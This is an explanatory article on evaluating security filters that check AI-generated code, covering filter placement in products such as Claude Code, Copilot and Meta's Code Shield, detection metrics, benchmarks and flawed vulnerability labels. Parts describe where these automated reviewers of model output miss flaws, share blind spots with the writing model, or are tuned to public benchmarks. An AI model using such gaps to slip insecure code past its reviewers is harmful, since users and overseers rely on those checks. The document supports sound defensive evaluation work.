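# Testing whether security filters on AI-generated code catch vulnerabilities

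## What an output filter is and how a detector is scored

Large language models write a growing share of new software, and some of what they write is insecure. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) gave coding tasks to seven models from Meta and OpenAI, and on average the models suggested insecure code about 30% of the time. An output filter checks code for likely security flaws after a model generates it, then acts on what it finds, for example by blocking the code or sending it back to the model for repair.

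Testing a filter means measuring how often it catches real flaws and how often it reports flaws that don't exist. Software engineers have measured the same things for decades in static analysis tools, which examine source code for likely vulnerabilities without running it. Many output filters are static analysis tools attached to a model, so most of the same terms apply.

### Where a filter sits and what it does with a finding

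The earliest place for a filter is the inline suggestion, the few lines that a coding assistant proposes while a programmer types. The filter has a fraction of a second to check them and no access to the rest of the code. It has more code to check when the model saves a whole file, and still more when an agent (a model that edits files and runs commands by itself) finishes a change across many files. The last common place is the pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the shared code. There the filter can run for minutes and check the rest of the project too.

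One product can occupy several of these positions. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes an add-on for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that works at three depths:

- After each file edit it searches the new text for risky calls such as `eval(`, which runs a string as code.
- When the agent finishes a turn, a separate call to a Claude model reviews up to 30 changed files.
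- When the agent commits or pushes its work, a slower review also reads surrounding code, such as the functions that call the new one, before it reports anything.

The commit review covers only commits that the agent makes. If a tester committed the same code by hand, this layer would not run, and the tester could easily record the lack of a warning as a miss.

The layers in Anthropic's add-on pass their findings to the model writing the code as instructions, but cannot stop a write or a commit. Other filters block the code, show the programmer a warning, or replace the suggestion. The choice depends partly on how much people trust the alerts. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first sent the findings of its own security reviewer to a private chat channel. Its security team turned on public comments once it was confident that the findings were genuine, and only later let the reviewer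 block changes.

Scoring is harder when a filter returns its findings to the model, because detection and repair can fail separately. The security agent that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers inside code editors applies its fixes and then scans the change again to confirm that the issues are gone. A clean second scan shows only that the scanner no longer reports the flaw, which may still be there in a form the scanner does not detect.

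### Pattern rules, data-flow analysis and model judges

A pattern rule describes what risky code looks like. The simplest kind is a regular expression, a template for matching text. Tools such as Semgrep match the code's syntax instead, so changing the spacing or a variable's name doesn't affect the result. Pattern rules are fast, give the same answer every time and work on fragments of code, but they handle context poorly. For example, a rule that looks for `eval(` fires whether the string inside is a harmless constant or text an untrusted user typed into a web form.

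Data-flow analysis supplies some of that context. The tool marks the places where outside data enters a program (sources) and the operations where such data could do harm (sinks). It then traces each value from its source to see whether it can reach a sink without passing through code that makes it safe. For example, a web shop might put a visitor's search term into a database command. If the raw term becomes part of the command's text, a visitor can write commands of their own. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue of weakness types kept by the US non-profit MITRE. If the programmer passes the term as a separate parameter, the database treats it only as data, and a good analyser reports nothing.

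GitHub, the code-hosting company, has an analyser of this type called CodeQL. Tracing values takes time and requires a reasonably complete program. GitHub now lets project administrators switch off individual checks on its coding agent, and its *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives the example of a project on which CodeQL runs for too long.

A language model can also act as the judge. It receives the code, prompted to look for security problems, and reports what it finds. This method doesn't need a separate rule for each flaw, and it can detect missing code, such as a check on whether a user may see a record. Anthropic lists authorization bypass among the issues that its model review can catch and string matching cannot.

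But a model judge's verdict on the same code can change from one run to the next, and there is no list of rules showing testers what it covers. The judge may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Anthropic starts the reviewer with a fresh context, so that it sees the change but not the reasoning behind it. This removes one source of bias, but Claude is still both writer and reviewer, so shared blind spots may remain.

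Products often mix the designs. AWS's *Reviewing code with Amazon Q Developer*, for instance, describes reviews that combine generative AI with rule-based reasoning.

### GitHub's filter of 2023 and Meta's Code Shield

In February 2023 GitHub added a filter for inline suggestions to Copilot, its coding assistant. When the filter recognised an insecure pattern, it blocked the suggestion and Copilot offered another. GitHub used language models to approximate static analysis tools because the models were fast and could judge incomplete fragments of code, which make up most inline suggestions and which data-flow tools handle badly.

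GitHub said that the filter targeted the most common vulnerable patterns, and it named three:

- hard-coded credentials, meaning passwords or keys written directly into the source code;
- SQL injection;
- path injection, in which outside input becomes part of a file path and can lead the program to files it should not open.

Some of these flaws are easier to see in a fragment than others. A hard-coded password is usually visible on the line itself. Detecting the two injections depends on knowing where a value came from, and the line needed to tell may be outside the fragment or not yet written. The filter then has to guess from names and common coding patterns. GitHub's announcement gave no figure for how often the guesses were right.

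Meta released its filter, Code Shield, with its Llama 3 models in 2024. The filter runs on a rule library called the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt and colleagues had published in December 2023 as part of a test for models. The library had 189 rules for 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. Its developers aimed to cover the ten most relevant patterns in each language and designed the tool to work on code too incomplete to parse.

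Code Shield keeps the delay short by scanning code in up to two stages, according to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The first layer looks for worrying patterns within 60 milliseconds. If it finds one, the code goes to a more thorough analysis that takes around 300 milliseconds. Otherwise, the code passes. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* and the current documentation (Meta, *CodeShield*) both report that 90% of cases need only the first layer. The description that accompanies the downloadable package (Meta, *CodeShield*) puts the figure above 98% of traffic. Meta does not explain the difference, but a different mix of code could account for it.

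The filter's second layer checks only the code that the first layer flags, so it can discard false alarms but cannot recover insecure code that the first layer missed. If the first layer flagged 90% of insecure snippets and the second confirmed 90% of those, the filter would catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of all insecure snippets.

Meta has been fairly open about the filter's scope. Bhatt and colleagues wrote that their detector primarily looks for insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. Wan and colleagues used the same detector to measure how often models suggest insecure code, and said the test focused on obviously insecure practices and excluded subtle bugs that depend on complex program logic. They called Code Shield "not a panacea" and recommended further analysis before code ships. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger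 set of safeguards for AI agents that includes the filter and that Meta runs in production.

### Which checks run by default in late 2026

GitHub has the clearest set of checks that run by default. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), they began in October 2025, when Copilot's agent started analysing its own new code. GitHub's current documentation lists four default checks for the agent, now called Copilot cloud agent. CodeQL analyses the code. A second tool compares newly added dependencies (outside packages that the code relies on) with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. Secret scanning searches for keys and tokens, and Copilot reviews the code separately. The agent tries to fix any problems these checks find before it completes the pull request.

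The security checks cost nothing extra. In June 2026, GitHub extended CodeQL, the dependency check and secret scanning to rival agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, when they work inside GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). These checks are also on by default and can be turned off in the repository's settings.

Elsewhere, users mostly have to opt in. Anthropic's add-on for Claude Code must be installed first, and Anthropic's `/security-review` command runs when a user types it. Smith (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that a newer Anthropic product, Claude Security, can now look for vulnerabilities in pull requests through GitHub's automation service.

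OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* also tells users to turn on review for each repository, and automatic review of every pull request is another setting. OpenAI offers a dedicated security review as a research preview to eligible paying customers, according to its *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*. This review runs on request unless a team configures it to run automatically. Cursor's *Security Review* explains that users have to create and configure a reviewer before it checks their pull requests. Amazon Q Developer, from AWS, can automatically review code as the programmer writes it, but users have to enable this feature.

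The same model can work behind different filters. When Claude works as an agent inside a GitHub repository, CodeQL checks its code by default. Claude Code in a programmer's own terminal runs without even Anthropic's checks until the programmer installs them. Readers therefore can't tell what was tested from a report that names the model but leaves out the product, the settings and the date.

Reporting thresholds also affect a detector's score. In GitHub, Codex's general code review posts only issues in its two most serious grades, P0 and P1. If it detected a milder flaw but didn't post it, a tester who counts posted comments would score a miss.

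### Insecure practice, weakness, vulnerability

People use the terms "insecure practice", "weakness" and "vulnerability" loosely, and a filter can be right about one and wrong about another. Bhatt and colleagues use "insecure practice" to mean any coding style or habit that presents a security risk. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is more concrete. One definition in NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary of official definitions, describes a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The first two terms overlap even in official usage, since one definition in NIST's *weakness* is poor coding practices, with CWE entries as examples.

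Meta's tutorial for Code Shield has a handy case. Its sample of insecure code stores a password after scrambling it with MD5, an old algorithm so fast that an attacker who steals the scrambled passwords can guess at the originals in bulk. In a live system with real accounts, that is a serious weakness. The same MD5 call in a program that merely checks whether two holiday photos are identical is a questionable habit with no victim. A pattern rule that looks for MD5 flags both. It is right both times if the question is about practices, and right once if the question is about exploitable vulnerabilities. (The tutorial's snippet also has a stray closing bracket, so it would not run at all. Nobody could exploit it as it stands, and it is bad practice all the same.)

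The opposite error also occurs. A page that shows any customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the web address may contain no suspicious function calls and no line that looks wrong on its own. A filter that looks for bad practices could pass this code while working as designed.

### Scoring the filter

To score a filter, a tester needs a set of code samples, each labeled as vulnerable or secure. These labels are the ground truth. Each sample falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a vulnerable sample that the filter flags, and a false negative is a vulnerable sample that it misses. A false positive is a secure sample that the filter flags, and a true negative is a secure sample that it lets through.

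Here is an invented example with 100 snippets, 20 of them vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the snippet | 16 true positives | 8 false positives | 24 |
| Filter passes the snippet | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of vulnerable snippets that the filter flags: 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%.
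- Precision is the share of flagged snippets that are vulnerable: 16 / (16 + 8) = 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of secure snippets that the filter flags: 8 / (8 + 72) = 10%.
- Prevalence is the share of all snippets that are vulnerable: 20 / 100 = 20%.

The false positive rate is the share of secure code that the detector flags, and it is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the eight mistakes are 10% of the secure code but 33% of the alerts. A programmer who deals with the alerts notices the share that are false, which also depends heavily on prevalence.

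Precision and recall don't show how often a detector flags secure code, because neither uses the true negatives. Bhatt and colleagues reported 96% precision and 79% recall for the detector behind Code Shield, but a reader would also need the proportion of secure samples in the test to calculate that rate.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute. The filter in the table scores 88%, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same snippets while catching no vulnerabilities.

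All of these numbers depend on what the labels mean. Suppose the 20 snippets labeled "vulnerable" all contain insecure practices, but six of the 16 the filter caught are harmless, like the MD5 check on the photos. A tester who counts only exploitable flaws would relabel those six as secure, giving 10 true positives, 14 false positives, 4 false negatives and 72 true negatives. Precision would drop from 67% to 42%, recall would drop from 80% to 71%, and the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 16%, even though the filter flagged the same 24 snippets.

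## Where the test code comes from

The invented example above started with 100 labeled snippets, but a real tester has to find the code first, and the choice of code can change which tool looks best. Testers of static analysis tools have mostly used small programs written as tests, real programs with known vulnerabilities, or real programs with inserted bugs. Anyone testing an output filter can also ask a model to write new code, though this has its own problems.

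### What NIST wanted from test code

In 2008 NIST began a series of exercises called the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE). NIST chose open-source programs, tool makers ran their own tools on them and sent in the warnings, and NIST's analysts checked a sample by hand. NIST did not rank the tools. The analysts could estimate precision from the sample, but not recall, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in those programs.

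NIST wanted test code that resembled production software and had known flaws, with enough flaws of enough types to support statistics. No source met all of these requirements. Ordinary open-source programs are realistic, but most of their flaws are unknown. Programs with CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities in real products) are also realistic, but usually have only a few labeled flaws each. Purpose-written test suites have plenty of labeled flaws, but their code is unrealistic. Later rounds of SATE used all of these sources, and the sixth turned to bugs injected into real programs.

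### Purpose-written cases: Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark

The US National Security Agency wrote the Juliet test suite, and NIST distributes it. Juliet contains tens of thousands of small programs, mainly in C, C++ and Java. Each case has a flawed function and at least one corrected function that does the same job, so a tester can check for both missed flaws and false alarms. Each flaw also appears in many versions. In the simplest, the program creates a bad value and uses it a few lines later. In others, the value passes through a loop, another function or another file, so a tester can see where a tool stops tracking it.

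Juliet's function names include the words "good" and "bad", and its comments point out the flaws. A data-flow analyser ignores both, but a tester has to strip them out before testing a model judge, which would read them.

The OWASP Benchmark serves a similar purpose for Java web applications. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, first released it in 2015. Version 1.2 has 2,740 cases in 11 categories, from SQL injection (504 cases) down to XPath injection (35). Each case is a servlet, a small Java program that answers a web request, and contains either one real vulnerability or one harmless imitation. An early case reads a cookie named "foo" and puts its value straight into a query to a directory service. Whoever controls the cookie can alter the query, so the case counts as vulnerable. The cases run together as a working web application, and OWASP intends every vulnerability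 in it to be exploitable.

OWASP scores a tool by subtracting its false positive rate from its true positive rate (another name for recall). A tool that catches 98% of the vulnerable cases and flags 5% of the safe ones scores 93. The invented filter in the previous section, with rates of 80% and 10%, would score 70. A tool that flags everything scores 0 despite its perfect recall. Flagging nothing also scores 0, and tossing a coin for each case would score about 0.

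The overall score is the average of the category scores, which gives decisions in small categories more weight, as Microsoft pointed out in a write-up of its own results. XPath injection and SQL injection each contribute one eleventh of the score, so one XPath case counts about 14 times as much as one SQL injection case.

### How a tool maker tunes to a public benchmark

OWASP publishes the answer key along with the test code. A tool maker can run its tool, look up every miss and false alarm, change the rules and run it again. Because many of the cases are similar, one change can correct the tool's results on a whole group of them.

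In 2019, SonarSource, the company behind the SonarQube analyser, described doing this in *Takeaways from building a SAST product*. Its developers worked on the benchmark's 1,572 injection cases. Their first version caught 27% of the vulnerable cases and flagged 21% of the safe ones. They then extended the analyser to follow values through arrays, collections and object fields, and added missing sources, sinks and cleaning functions. After these changes, it caught 74% of the vulnerable cases and flagged 30% of the safe ones.

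This was probably real progress, since production code uses arrays and collections too. But then the developers began to disagree with the answer key. Some cases place the flaw behind an `if` statement whose condition is never true. OWASP treats these as safe, while SonarSource thought a flaw in dead code still deserved a warning. In 78% of the cases on path traversal (another name for path injection), the supposed flaw was that the code created an object for a file the user had named. SonarSource considered that harmless until the program reads or writes the file.

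The company dropped 372 of the 1,572 test cases. On the remaining 1,200, its tool caught 85% of the vulnerable cases and flagged 1% of the safe ones, for a score of 84. The earlier figures give a score of 44. The published results aren't detailed enough to show how much of the increase came from a better analyser and how much from an easier set of test cases.

SonarSource decided not to aim for a score of 100, but other companies advertise one. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* reports that the company's scanner caught every vulnerable case and flagged no safe one. That is good evidence about these 2,740 files but weaker evidence about other code, because developers can get the same score by improving the analysis or by fitting the rules to the cases. OWASP warns that most of the cases are considerably simpler than real applications. In *Enhancing SAST detection leveraging benchmarks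 for measuring progress*, SonarSource, now called Sonar, advises organizations to test tools on their own code too.

### Six C analysers on 192 real vulnerabilities

In *Testing Static Analysis Tools*, Zitser, Lippmann and Leek (2004) criticized an earlier evaluation for using simple examples that had no complex control flow and passed no values between functions. They argued that such examples could not represent the code in internet servers, but granted that simple cases are useful for diagnosis. One tool in the earlier evaluation could not tell a safe call from a dangerous one even in the simplest case.

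Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran six analysers on 27 open-source programs for their 2022 paper, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*. The programs, which included OpenSSL, PHP and the video tool FFmpeg, had a total of 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. Five of the analysers were free, and the sixth was a commercial product that the researchers did not name. They switched on every check each tool had for the types of vulnerability in the set, which gave the tools a better chance of finding the vulnerabilities than their default settings would have.

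It was hard to decide whether a tool had found a vulnerability. Some CVE reports identify the mistake itself and others only the function where the program crashes, while analysers usually flag the place where the damage would occur. In one function from the Libxml2 library, the mistake is a size calculation on line 3 that can overflow. None of the six tools flagged that line, but three flagged later lines that use the result. Lipp and colleagues therefore compared whole functions instead of lines. They checked this choice on seven of the programs, and on average the mistake and its effect were in the same function for 92% of the vulnerabilities.

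They then counted detections under four rules. The commercial tool did best under each of them:

| What counts as a detection | Share of the 192 vulnerabilities that the best tool found |
|---|---|
| Any alert in at least one affected function | 53% |
| An alert of the right weakness class in at least one affected function | 30% |
| Any alert in every affected function | 36% |
| An alert of the right weakness class in every affected function | 20% |

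The tool's output is identical in all four rows, yet recall ranges from 20% to 53%. The best rule for an output filter depends on what the filter does with its alerts. A filter that blocks the code can keep the flaw out even if it names the wrong weakness. But if the filter sends the finding back to a model for repair, a wrong diagnosis may lead the model to change correct code and leave the flaw in place.

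The loosest rule also favors tools that flag a lot, since a tool that flagged every function would find every vulnerability. Measuring precision would reveal this problem, but Lipp and colleagues could not calculate it because large programs may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. Instead, they reported the share of functions that each tool flagged. The best combinations of tools missed 30% to 69% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 47% to 80% for the best single tool, but flagged about 15 percentage points more functions. Only 0.4% of all functions contained a known vulnerability, so most of the extra flags were probably false alarms.

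Lipp and colleagues report that evaluations on synthetic suites have often found detection rates around 80%. In an earlier evaluation, Infer, a free analyser from Meta, found 79% of the flaws in four categories of Juliet, a synthetic suite. When Lipp and colleagues tested it on real programs, it was among the three weakest tools.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools. CodeQL ran for more than two weeks on the Binutils programs without producing results, so Lipp and colleagues recorded all 59 of their vulnerabilities as misses for CodeQL. Known vulnerabilities are also a skewed sample. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser. A bug that a tool catches before release usually gets no CVE, so a collection of CVEs probably over-represents the bugs that such tools miss.

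### Seven Java tools on synthetic and real code

Lipp and colleagues had to rely on other people's work for results on synthetic code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, ran the same tools on both synthetic and real code. They began with 161 tools that support Java and kept seven that were free, maintained, well documented and usable from the command line.

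The synthetic code came from the OWASP Benchmark. The real code was a collection of 165 open-source programs, each with one CVE, in both vulnerable and repaired versions. Three security experts checked where each flaw was. Building the collection took 13.5 person-months and checking it took another three, which helps explain why such collections are rare.

On the OWASP cases Li and colleagues reported F1, which combines precision and recall:

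F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On the real programs, the researchers counted how many of the 165 CVEs each tool found, again under looser and stricter rules. The loosest rule accepted any alert in an affected file. The strictest required an alert in an affected method (a function in a Java program) with the right weakness type, which they confirmed by hand.

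| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | CVEs found, loosest rule | CVEs found, strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 3 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 34 | 17 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 60 | 9 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 24 | 11 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 57 | 21 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 22 | 9 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 29 | 4 |

Contrast ranked first on the synthetic OWASP Benchmark but found only one of the 165 real vulnerabilities (CVEs). Horusec ranked fifth on the benchmark but found the most CVEs, 21 (12.7%). SpotBugs came second on both, so the benchmark ranking was still somewhat informative. Together, the seven tools found 48 CVEs (29%). The ranking also depended on the matching rule. Semgrep led with 60 under the loosest rule but fell to nine under the strictest.

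Contrast's result could come from tuning, but a tool with narrow coverage would produce much the same pattern. Contrast had 46 rules, compared with 1,065 for CodeQL, and a small set of rules can cover simple cases in 11 categories well but little else.

Li and colleagues also examined why the tools missed the other 117 CVEs. Three had no matching rule in any tool, and 24 were of a kind that static analysis generally handles badly. For the remaining 90, rules for the weakness existed but were too crude. Path traversal is an example. In a typical OWASP case, a cookie's value becomes part of a file name a few lines later in the same method. In CVE-2018-9159, one method stores a path inside an object and another method uses it later, so the analyser has to connect the two. The researchers report that SpotBugs and CodeQL detected all of the synthetic path traversal cases and 16.7% of the real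 ones.

Even a correct hit can be partly luck. Li and colleagues also ran the tools on the repaired versions, and SpotBugs repeated its warning for 16 of the 17 CVEs it had found. Something that the repair had not changed evidently triggered those warnings. Horusec repeated its warning for six of its 21 CVEs and CodeQL for five of its 11. Counting only the warnings that disappeared after the repair would leave Horusec with 15 CVEs, CodeQL with six and SpotBugs with one. Where the warning remained, an output filter would have stopped both the vulnerable version and the repaired one.

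Of the 165 CVEs in the real programs, 38 came from a single library, jackson-databind, and no tool found any of them. Without that library, Horusec's recall would rise to 16.5% (21 of 127). That is still low, but the change shows how much one project can affect the results in a sample of this size.

A tool can also identify published vulnerabilities from existing knowledge of them, without analyzing the code. One component of Horusec compares a program's libraries with a list of versions known to be vulnerable, and it identified another 49 CVEs. Li and colleagues left these out of the count for that reason. A model judge may have a similar advantage that is harder to remove, because its training data may have included the CVE report and the repair. Neither kind of knowledge helps much with newly generated code.

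Some test code labelled "real-world" hardly fits the description. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, used the term for ten C# projects that they had prepared for the test. Each was 3,500 to 5,500 characters long, and together they had 63 vulnerabilities, about one for every 550 to 900 characters. The programs that Lipp and colleagues used had one known vulnerability for every 6,000 lines. On the C# projects, three language models reached F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 for three static analysers. Receiving each project whole in a single prompt gave the models an advantage that would shrink on a program like FFmpeg, which has more than 400,000 lines.

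### Injected bugs

Injection is meant to provide both realistic code and reliable labels. The tester adds flaws to a real program and therefore knows their number and location. LAVA, a well-known tool for C programs, finds input bytes that a program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that makes the program access memory out of bounds whenever those bytes have a particular value. This can produce many flaws, each with an input that triggers it.

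But injected bugs may be too easy a test. According to Lipp and colleagues, they are relatively simple to spot because they usually change a single instruction, for example by making an array index off by one. The program also keeps any flaws it had before the injection, so an alert elsewhere in the code is not necessarily a false alarm.

Magma, the source of 111 of the 192 vulnerabilities in the C study, consists of real bugs that developers had fixed, put back into recent versions of the same programs. The bugs keep their original complexity, but the supply depends on what people have found and reported. Newer surrounding code could have made the old bugs harder to detect, but Lipp and colleagues saw no clear difference in detection between Magma's programs and those with their original bugs.

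### Code that a model writes on request

People wrote almost all of the code described so far, but an output filter inspects code written by a model. Testers can collect such code by giving a model coding tasks. They then have to label the answers themselves, because nobody knows beforehand which will be vulnerable, and a different model will produce different answers.

Later studies followed the method Pearce and colleagues used in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a study of GitHub Copilot. They wrote short, unfinished programs that had no vulnerabilities but stopped where a particular weakness might appear, and let Copilot continue. To compare weakness types, they used 54 of these scenarios, based on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses.

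Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of Pearce and colleagues' study and described where the scenarios came from. Some were examples from CodeQL's documentation, some were MITRE's examples, and Pearce and colleagues invented the rest. At least 14 of the 29 Python scenarios came from CodeQL's material, and CodeQL then checked the code that Copilot wrote for them. This may be acceptable in a study of Copilot, but it would be a poor test of a filter that runs CodeQL, because those scenarios are based on CodeQL's own examples of what it can find.

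The replication also shows how unstable such a sample is. Majdinasab and colleagues wanted 25 solutions per scenario but had to discard duplicates and code with syntax errors. For one scenario, they had one usable program, whereas Pearce and colleagues had 25.

The wording of a task can also determine the result. If a task demands an outdated algorithm by name, the model cannot both obey and write secure code. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) used a cleaned-up version of the prompts in Meta's CYBERSECEVAL, which Meta built with its own detector. The cleaned set has 1,404 prompts in eight languages and leaves out tasks that were insecure by design, along with names and comments that gave away the label.

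More of the material in SecEvalPlus comes from people. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes it as part of CodeSecEval, a collection of 255 Python tasks. SecEvalPlus covers MITRE's top 25 weaknesses, minus eight that are uncommon in Python. Each task comes with an insecure solution, a secure solution and tests. In one task, the insecure solution builds a shell command as text and runs it, while the secure one passes the arguments as a list, so the shell never interprets them. A tester can run the tests on a model's code instead of relying on a scanner to label it.

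BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025) has larger tasks. A model writes the server side of a web application from a specification, for example in a given Python framework. Functional tests then check that the application works, and attack programs try to exploit it while it runs. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability.

The specification can also trigger alerts by itself. BaxBench requires the server to accept connections on every network address the machine has, so that the tests can reach it, and Semgrep has a rule against that setting. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues found that this was the most frequent alert on the 84 Python tasks they used in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). They counted a program as flagged if it had any alert. If the tool overlooked an exploitable flaw in a program but raised the network alert, the program would still count as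 a catch.

### What RiskyPy's selection does to recall

Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) generated the tasks in *RiskyPy* automatically. They listed 12 risky areas of Python programming, such as running shell commands and parsing XML, and combined them in ones, twos and threes to get 298 combinations. A language model wrote a task for each combination without mentioning security. To remove tasks that were too hard, they kept only those that a small model could solve with working code.

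Next, GPT-4o mini solved the task, and two free analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, scanned the solution. The pipeline kept the task if either analyser reported a problem. Otherwise, the language model reworded the task to encourage riskier choices. The pipeline dropped the task after three failed attempts. This left 101 tasks.

Suppose a model writes one vulnerable program for each of 100 tasks, and an analyser detects 40 of the flaws, a recall of 40%. If the tester keeps only the tasks on which the analyser raised an alert, 40 programs remain, and the analyser's recall on them is 100%. Recall rises only because the sample no longer includes the programs the analyser missed. If another model then solved the same 40 tasks, some of its flaws would differ and recall would fall below 100%, but it would probably stay far above 40%.

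The published figures fit this pattern. Lunghi and colleagues, some of whom also built RiskyPy, ran Semgrep and Bandit on working but insecure programs from three models. The analysers flagged 80% to 94% of them on a 73-task version of RiskyPy, 32% to 42% on BaxBench and 4% to 6% on SecEvalPlus. The BaxBench range excludes one model that produced only 12 working programs.

The scan cannot explain all of that gap. Only four of the 298 combinations dropped out because the analysers still found nothing after three rewordings, and only four of the 101 surviving tasks had needed riskier wording. Much of the gap probably came from the choice of areas, because both analysers have rules for areas such as shell commands and XML parsing. Removing the hard tasks seems to have contributed too. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues gave two other models the removed tasks, Bandit found nothing wrong with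 27% to 30% of the solutions, compared with 5% to 10% for the tasks they kept.

The three sets also define "insecure" differently. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench uses working attacks, and Lunghi and colleagues used a language model to judge the programs in RiskyPy. Some of the difference in recall may therefore come from the labels rather than the code. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 76% to 90% of all working programs, including secure ones, so they were unlikely to miss many insecure ones.

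Chenail-Larcher and colleagues built RiskyPy to test ways of making models write safer code, and they acknowledge that it may favour what Bandit and Semgrep can detect. Two weaknesses on MITRE's list do not appear in the analysers' findings. One is missing authorization, the flaw in the earlier invoice example. The other is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. A tester who used the findings as labels could not tell whether a filter catches either weakness.

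## Deciding which code is vulnerable and which alerts count

Once testers have collected some code, they need an oracle, which is a way to decide which pieces are vulnerable. It can be a project's history of security fixes, an expert, a set of attacks, a language model or another scanner. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) surveyed nine studies of secure code generation from 2025 and found that five used CodeQL as a security checker. A scanner's results make poor labels for a filter that runs similar rules, because both will miss the same flaws. The other oracles make mistakes too. Each wrong label can make a filter's correct result look like an error, or hide a real error.

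### Labels from security fixes

Most large collections of real vulnerable code are labeled using past fixes. The collector finds commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that repaired a vulnerability, either by following links in CVE records or by searching commit messages for security-related words. For every function that such a commit changed, the old version is labeled "vulnerable" and the new version "secure". Functions that the commit did not change are usually also counted as secure.

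The method takes little enough effort to label hundreds of thousands of functions. But its labels are correct only if the commit fixed a vulnerability and every function it changed was vulnerable. A commit message that mentions "memory" may have nothing to do with unsafe memory use. Developers also tidy up unrelated code while they fix a flaw, and some fixes require harmless changes elsewhere. For example, if fixing a buffer overflow adds a size parameter to one function, every function that calls it has to change too, and the method labels all of the callers "vulnerable".

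Several groups have audited these labels by reading the code. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi checked 70 functions from each of four datasets (*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, 2023). Risse, Liu and Böhme spent more than 150 hours on 100 functions from each of three datasets (*Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, 2024). Ding, Fu and colleagues had three reviewers vote on 50 functions per dataset (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024), but took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit found correct.

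| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 65% | 60% |

Samples of this size have a margin of error of roughly 10 points, which cannot explain a range of 24% to 80% for Devign. The auditors seem to have asked different questions. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, did not check whether anyone could exploit it, and counted ambiguous cases as correct. One such case was a function that merely calls the vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions when the vulnerability was spread over several of them. (Risse and colleagues suggest another reason, that the 2023 audit included functions labeled secure, but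 Croft and colleagues write that they checked only the vulnerable ones.)

The causes of labeling errors differ between datasets. Risse and colleagues traced 54% of the wrong labels in Devign, whose creators searched commit messages for keywords, to commits that had not fixed a vulnerability. In DiverseVul, such commits accounted for only 3% of the wrong labels, while knock-on changes like the extra parameter accounted for 66%.

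Wrong labels can make a poor detector look good. Croft and colleagues trained a detector on each dataset and ran it on the functions they had audited. All of these functions were originally labelled "vulnerable", so every alert counted as correct and the detector's precision was 100%. With corrected labels, precision fell to 71% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 20% on D2A, a dataset whose labels come from a static analyser. A detector that flagged every function would have had slightly higher precision on all three.

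Duplicates are a separate problem because they can make test scores misleading. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in the CVEFixes dataset, and 12.7% of those in BigVul, were exact copies of functions in the training data. A detector trained on that data could recognise the copies without analysing them. In D2A, each distinct function had an average of 57 near-copies. When Croft and colleagues removed the overlap between D2A's training and test data, their detector's recall fell from 63% to 5%. A filter made of hand-written rules has no training data to memorise, but duplicates still distort its score because one catch or miss counts many times.

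Ding and colleagues tried to fix both problems in a dataset called PrimeVul. They merged four older datasets and removed duplicates, ignoring differences in spacing. They then kept a function as vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

- It was the only function that the security fix changed.
- The CVE's description in the US National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

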